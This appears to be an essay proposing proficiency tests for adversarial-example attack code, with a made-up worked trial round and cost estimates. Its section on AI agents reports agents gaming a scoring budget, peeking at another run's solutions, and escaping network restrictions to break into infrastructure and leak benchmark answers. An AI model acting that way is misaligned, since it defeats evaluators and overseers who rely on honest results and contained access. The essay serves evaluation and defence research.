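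An attack method that works against one defence may be of little use against others. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, and they list six recurring approaches, such as attacking the whole defence, including any steps that clean up the image, or changing the loss to make the search easier. The most common approach applied to seven of the thirteen defences. A group that had mastered only that approach could pass a test built around it and still have no suitable attack for many of the other defences.

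*AutoAdvExBench* provides more direct evidence, although it tested AI agents and not research groups. It includes 24 teaching versions of defences, rewritten to be easy to analyse, and the messier code researchers published for real defences. In the final version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke 75% and 79% of the teaching versions, a difference of about one defence, but 13% and 30% of the real ones. A proficiency test built from tidy examples would have rated the two models almost equal.

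Current agents are much stronger than those, so the percentages are out of date. The gap also reflects how hard it is to read untidy research code, as well as how hard it is to design an attack. But evaluators of real defences need both skills, and a clean test item requires little skill at reading untidy code.

Failures on a simple classifier should carry over to more complicated models more reliably than passes do. A group that cannot find a planted input, or whose code exceeds the perturbation budget, has a fault that will probably affect its work on those models too.

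### Models that stay on a company's servers

Many of the most important language models are available only as a service. The company running such a model could change it, its hidden instructions or its safety filters during a round without telling anyone. Participants who tested the model in the last week would then have measured a different item from those who tested it in the first.

BIPM dealt with drifting kilograms by weighing them before and after they travelled. Similarly, a provider could send the same set of prompts to the service throughout the round and look for changes in the answers. It would need many repetitions, because the answers vary even when nothing has changed. Even if the model stays the same, the company may move it to different hardware or software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the same model can give diverging answers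 to a short question on different systems, and uses the numerical differences to identify the system. The same technique might warn a provider of such a change. Without such a check, participants may never find out, because services often do not disclose their arithmetic precision or what other work shares the hardware, as Shanmugavelu and colleagues note.

Restricted access also usually limits the test to attacks that work from the model's answers, because most services do not let users compute gradients. The company running the service can see every attempt, and might suspend a participant's account or block a successful attack before other participants have tried it. If the company later withdraws the model, the test provider can no longer recheck a disputed result.

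A company could solve most of these problems by keeping an unchanged copy of its model online for the round and giving all participants the same access. The test provider would then depend on a company whose own product was under attack.

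## A trial round for attack code, worked through with numbers

As of December 2026, no organisation appears to run a proficiency test for attack code. The closest thing in AI is joint testing by government institutes, but not every institute that took part ran the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the documented roles of all ten members of the institutes' network in its three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Institutes can divide up a joint study this way, but every participant in a proficiency test has to make the whole measurement, because the purpose is to find out who makes mistakes.

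### Planted faults in security testing

A closer precedent comes from computer security, where NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits laboratories that check whether cryptographic products meet US government standards. For some kinds of test, the laboratory receives a product made with deliberate faults. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) requires it to find the faults, document them and name the requirement that each one breaks. The product is confidential, and a laboratory that uses it for anything else may face action over its accreditation. Applicants also sit an exam, answer assessors' questions and demonstrate the test tools, so the programme tests people as well as equipment.

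NVLAP's examiners know which faults the product contains, just as a provider knows which adversarial inputs it planted in a model, so they do not need to compare laboratories.

NVLAP also forbids a laboratory from testing a product that its staff helped design or build. In machine learning, the designers of a defence are usually the first to evaluate it.

### The items and the instructions

This example round uses made-up results. Eight research groups each receive two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 1,000 images. They may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

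| Model | Images | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | A verifier has proved them safe |
| Small | 200 | Each has at least one adversarial version |
| Large | 600 | The model classifies them correctly before an attack |

The round needs two models because verifiers can settle nearly every image only for small or specially trained networks. Participants will probably guess that the small model is the one with known answers, but the provider shuffles its 400 images, so nobody can tell from the order which ones are safe.

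The large model should not be one already widely used to test attacks. Croce and colleagues note that researchers have tested new attacks on the same two published models so often that some attacks may already overfit to them. On one of them, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points of robust accuracy. That is about a fifth of an image in a set of 600, so a round with that model could not separate good groups from very good ones.

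Before downloading anything, each group sends the provider a hash of its attack code. After that it may write only what it needs to load the models. This is a version of the clinical rule against giving test samples special treatment, and it stops a group from tuning its attack to the items. Each group then returns:

- an altered version of all 1,000 images, including those on which its attack failed
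- a list of the images on which it claims success
- the code version, library and settings
- the number of forward and backward passes for each image

The pass counts show whether an attack searched at all, which one library's attack in AttackBench did not.

The provider also publishes a hash of the answer key combined with a long random number, and releases the key and the number after the deadline. Participants can then confirm that nobody changed the answers during the round.

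### Checking the returned images

The provider runs the same program on every returned image:

1. Look up the provider's own copy of the original image by its number. Never use an original that the group sent back, because the group may have resized, reordered or altered it.
2. Reject the altered image if it has the wrong dimensions, or if any pixel value is missing or lies outside the range from 0 to 1.
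3. Subtract the original and find the largest change to any pixel value. Accept the image only if this is at most 8/255 plus a tolerance of 0.000001.
4. Run the accepted image through the provider's copy of the model, by itself and in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack has succeeded if the label is wrong.
5. Compare the outcome with the group's list of claims. Record every claim that failed and the step at which it failed, as well as any success that the group did not claim.

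For an original image *x* with correct label *y*, an altered image *x′* and a model *f*, a success is valid if

$$0\le x'_j\le 1,\qquad |x'_j-x_j|\le \varepsilon+\tau\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad f(x')\neq y$$

where *j* runs over the 3,072 pixel values, ε is 8/255 and τ is the tolerance.

The tolerance only has to cover rounding error. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so code that enforces the limit should exceed it by well under a millionth, if at all. A millionth is about 1/4,000 of the difference between two neighbouring shades in an ordinary image file, so no group gains anything useful from it. If the provider asked for images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, it would need no tolerance. But it would have to state this requirement in the instructions, because some attacks stop working when their images are rounded.

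The wording of step 3 matters because faulty code sometimes produces a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something comes out false. A program that rejects images whose change is greater than the limit would therefore let NaN through, whereas one that accepts only changes up to the limit would not. Step 2 should catch NaN first, but accepting only changes up to the limit provides a second check with no extra work.

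The provider should test this program with planted faults too. Before the round, a colleague could prepare a file in which one image exceeds the limit by 1/255, two images are swapped and another contains a NaN, and see whether the program finds all of these faults.

### One faulty group and one weak group

One group's code centres each projection on the latest image instead of the original, so ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 20/255. The code stops as soon as the model's label changes. No value can move more than 8/255 in the first four steps, so successes within those steps are valid.

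The group claims success on 324 of the 600 ordinary images and reports a robust accuracy of 46%. The provider's program rejects 60 of these claims. That leaves 264 valid successes and a robust accuracy of 56%.

Each rejected image's largest change is 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20/255, which also points to extra steps of 2/255 as the cause. Rounding errors would have left the changes only just above 8/255.

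The group might not get 56% after repairing its code. The repaired code would still find the 264 valid successes, because a correct projection changes nothing in the first four steps. It might also find valid adversarial versions of some of the other 60 images.

A second group reports 62%, and all 228 of its successes are valid. But it mistakenly set the step size to 0.5/255 instead of 2/255, so its attack could change a pixel value by at most 5/255 in ten steps. The provider can see this because it also asked for the failed images. None of the group's 1,000 images has a change larger than 5/255, although an attack that keeps failing would normally use the whole budget.

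The other six groups have sound code and report 51.5%, 52%, 52%, 53%, 53.5% and 54%. The median of all eight reports is 52.5%, which the provider takes as the consensus value. Before the round, the provider set σ, the spread it expects between competent groups, at 2 percentage points, or 12 images.

| Group | Reported robust accuracy | After the check | z-score of the report | Known adversarial inputs broken, of 200 | False claims on 200 safe images |
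|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sound groups | 51.5% to 54% | Unchanged | −0.5 to 0.75 | 184 to 193 | 0 |
| Faulty projection | 46% | 56% | −3.25 | 170 | 38 |
| Small steps | 62% | 62% | 4.75 | 122 | 0 |

The provider can also combine the valid successes of all eight groups. Together, the groups broke 294 of the 600 ordinary images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 51%, which is lower than any single group's valid result.

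### The honest group with the same score

The faulty group's z-score is (46 − 52.5)/2, or −3.25, which requires corrective action. If the group that reported 46% had instead had sound code and the best attack in the round, the eight reported percentages, the consensus and every z-score would be the same. A provider that collected only percentages would still tell that group to look for a fault.

Checking the returned images distinguishes the two cases. All 324 of the honest group's successes pass, so the true robust accuracy is at most 46% and the consensus was too high.

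If the provider corrects the faulty group's figure from 46% to 56% and scores it again, the median rises to 53.25% and the group's z-score becomes about 1.4, which is no cause for concern. Rescoring is therefore not enough, and the provider has to report false claims separately.

Scoring everyone against the best valid result causes a different problem. If the honest group brings the bound down to 46%, the other six sound groups lie between 5.5 and 8 points above it. Dividing by σ gives scores from 2.75 to 4, so five of the six would score at least 3 and need corrective action. A proficiency test should not fail competent laboratories whose code has nothing wrong with it because they didn't invent another group's attack.

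It would be fairer to base the pass mark on the images with known answers, and to give participants the best valid result only for information. A pass might require breaking at least 180 of the 200 known adversarial inputs and making no false claims, apart from borderline cases that depend on the hardware. A group with a 95% chance of breaking each input will break about 190, give or take 3, and will almost never fall below 180. A group with an 80% chance will break about 160, give or take 6, and will almost never reach 180. These figures treat the inputs as independent, which is optimistic, since an attack that misses one image may miss similar ones for the same reason. Under this rule, the six sound groups pass and the other two fail.

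The 200 safe images help little in finding faulty groups, because the distance check would have rejected the 38 false claims on them anyway. They are mainly useful for testing the provider. If an altered version of a safe image passes every step, either the proof does not hold for the model as the provider runs it or the checking program has a bug.

### Attack code written by AI agents

AI agents can now write attack code, and researchers who let them do so have already encountered several of the faults this round would test for.

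*AutoAdvExBench* uses almost the same format as the trial round. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered copies within the perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The benchmark then recomputes the model's accuracy on those copies. The score does not depend on how the agent made them, and there is no query budget. The baseline is an average accuracy of 85.8%, measured when the images are returned unaltered.

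The team also recorded that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of 51 real defences in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, got a one-step attack to work on 13 and got PGD to work on 11. Those figures date from early 2025 and current agents do much better, but one failure is still instructive. The agent could not differentiate one part of a defence, so it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the image's pixel values. The code ran without an error and its gradient was not zero, but following it did not help the attack. The resulting images would pass the provider's check, so only the known adversarial inputs would expose the weak attack.

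Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains the agents' logs and each defence's accuracy with and without the attack. Outsiders can therefore trace a bad result to the point where the agent went wrong. Few human researchers keep such a complete record of how they wrote an attack, so in this respect AI-written code may be easier to audit.

*Claudini* reports an agent that broke its budget, apparently on purpose. Claude was improving attacks that add a short string of text, with a fixed maximum length, to a request. After about 95 versions it had run out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It made the string longer than allowed, searched for lucky random starting points and began each run from the previous best string. Its score on the training example improved greatly, but the gain did not carry over to examples it had not seen.

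An agent running GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that broke no rule. Its task was to find inputs that would make a model produce a given random text. The input was allowed to be longer than that text, so the agent put a copy of the text into its starting input. This scored far better than its other attempts, but when the team tried the method on a realistic attack, it did worse than existing methods with tuned settings. The provider's program would accept such results because the inputs are valid, so a provider has to change the model or the task between rounds to discover that the method is narrow.

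In the same study, an agent did something close to collusion. It noticed that a separate Claude run was using the same GPUs, looked at that run's current solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped the agent and restarted from an earlier point. Clinical laboratories are not allowed to compare answers before the deadline, and a provider would have to extend that rule to participants' agents. The groups would also need to run their agents on separate computers, because the rule would be of little use if the agents shared one.

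Agents can arrive at the same idea without any contact. The two best agents in *Claudini*, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, did this with an idea for an attack. That idea was good, but two agents might converge on a bad one just as easily. The provider should therefore ask which model wrote the code as well as which library the code uses, and compare results by model when looking for shared faults.

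One precaution is to prevent the agent from editing the scoring program. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent that develops jailbreaks can edit only one file. A fixed program runs this file against the target models, three AI judges grade the answers, and the score determines whether the agent's latest change is kept. The trial round goes further by running the final check on the provider's own computer.

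The answer key needs better protection than a clinical provider would give it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards searched for the solutions to a benchmark. They got around network restrictions by exploiting unknown vulnerabilities, and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A provider should keep the answer key on a computer with no network connection until the deadline, and use new images in every round in case the old ones have leaked.

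### Who could run it, and what it would cost

The provider needs statistical skill, experience of running comparisons and no stake in the results, so a metrology institute is a natural choice. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has a new Centre for AI Measurement, with a launch event scheduled for 10 November 2026. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists aims that include more repeatable and comparable ways of assessing AI, and methods for quantifying uncertainty. Find a Tender (2026), the UK government's procurement service, lists a contract worth £10.5 million before tax, running from April 2026 to March 2030, for research on evaluation and performance measures, particularly for highly capable systems. According to *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026), a call for evidence that closed on 9 October will help determine which testing problems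 the Centre takes on first.

A metrology institute would probably need outside help to choose the models and judge how hard the planted inputs should be. Most people with that expertise belong to groups that would want to participate, and anyone who helps prepare a round can't take part in it. An AI company would have the skills but also an interest in how robust its own products look. A government AI institute is a reasonable alternative, particularly for language models.

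Computing would be a small part of the cost. If the provider ran a verifier on 1,000 candidate images for the small model, for up to 1,000 seconds each, the work would take at most 12 days on one machine. A participant would need up to 2 million passes, which would take about 17 minutes at 2,000 passes a second. Each group's 1,000 images would take up about 3 MB as 8-bit files, so they would be easy to check.

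Staff time would cost much more. The provider would plausibly need three months and each of the eight groups a week, or 21 weeks in total. At £2,000 a week, the round would cost £42,000, which is 0.4% of the value of the NPL contract. Later rounds should be cheaper, because the provider could reuse its software and instructions. A round with language models would cost more, because people would have to grade the answers.

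Public funders would probably have to pay for the first few rounds. Clinical laboratories take part because the law requires it, whereas a research group that volunteers has little to gain and might be embarrassed. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier website, RobustML, that collected claims about defences and relied entirely on volunteers to test them. Too few did so to give a full picture of the field.

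Participants also need their own computers. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the computing, data and funding behind it were at most partly independent. The trial round needs only one GPU, so most groups could use their own. For a large language model, the provider might have to lend computing time to some participants, and it could then cut off a group mid-round.

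### What should happen after a failure

A laboratory that fails an NVLAP proficiency test has to find and correct the cause, and may lose its accreditation. A university research group has no accreditation to lose, so the consequences would have to come from elsewhere. A conference could ask the designers of a new defence to state whether their attack code had passed a recent round. The conference should not make a pass compulsory at first, because nobody yet knows whether groups that pass produce better evaluations.

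In the first rounds, the provider should probably keep the names of failing groups confidential, since research groups may fear bad publicity as much as the pathologists of 1949 did. The provider could send each group its rejected images with the reasons for rejection, then offer a repeat test with new images. But if a fault is in a public library, the library's other users need to know about it, and the provider can tell them without naming any participant.

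NVLAP also treats laboratories' everyday reports as a continuing proficiency test, and incorrect reports can lead to suspension. Conferences could do something similar for attack code by running the provider's check on the altered images behind every submitted paper. This would examine a group's real results instead of its performance on an announced test.

### Cheaper alternatives

That check requires researchers to share their altered images, which is easy because a full set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes up only about 31 MB. If researchers published them, anybody could find over-budget successes in a few minutes, and the 2024 attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere would not have needed a long investigation. Later researchers could also concentrate on the images that the original attack had failed to break. For language models, publishing successful jailbreaks could help people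 misuse the models, so it would be better to deposit them with reviewers or a government institute.

Publishing the images is the best first step, because it catches invalid images, one of the two kinds of fault, more reliably than a periodic test of volunteers could. It does little to catch weak attacks, because their images are all valid.

Shared attack code removes the errors that researchers introduce when they rewrite each other's algorithms. But it spreads any remaining fault to everyone who uses it, as happened with the four libraries that discarded successful images. Sharing the checking program carries less risk because the program is short and has to do the same thing for every attack on the same kind of model. A second group can also write its own version in an afternoon to see whether the two agree.

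Central retesting does address weak attacks. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models independently of their designers. If the designers submit only their own AutoAttack result, without the model, RobustBench labels the entry "unverified" and may later remove it. AutoAttack also gives a warning when its gradient-free attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient-based attacks have finished, a sign of gradient masking. One model prompted this warning's introduction. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running the gradient-free attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

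The project's current state is hard to judge from outside. RobustBench advertises more than 120 models on its leaderboard and more than 80 to download, the same totals as in the 2021 version of its paper. Either the collection has grown slowly or nobody has updated the text. Its software instructions recommend the latest development version and warn that automatic downloads may not work with the stable release.

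The collection also offers a free test for attack code. One of its models has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A group can download this model, run its own code on the same test images and compare the results. A result of 66% would strongly suggest that the attack is weak, and one of 50% would be a good reason to check the altered images. A good result would not convince others that the code works, because the answer is public, but the group can still use the test to find its own bugs.

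RobustBench can standardise its retesting only by excluding models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation procedure every time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard attack works reliably on such defences, so each needs an adaptive attack. The designers of an excluded defence therefore have to rely on attack code that they or another group wrote for it, and no central service checks that code.
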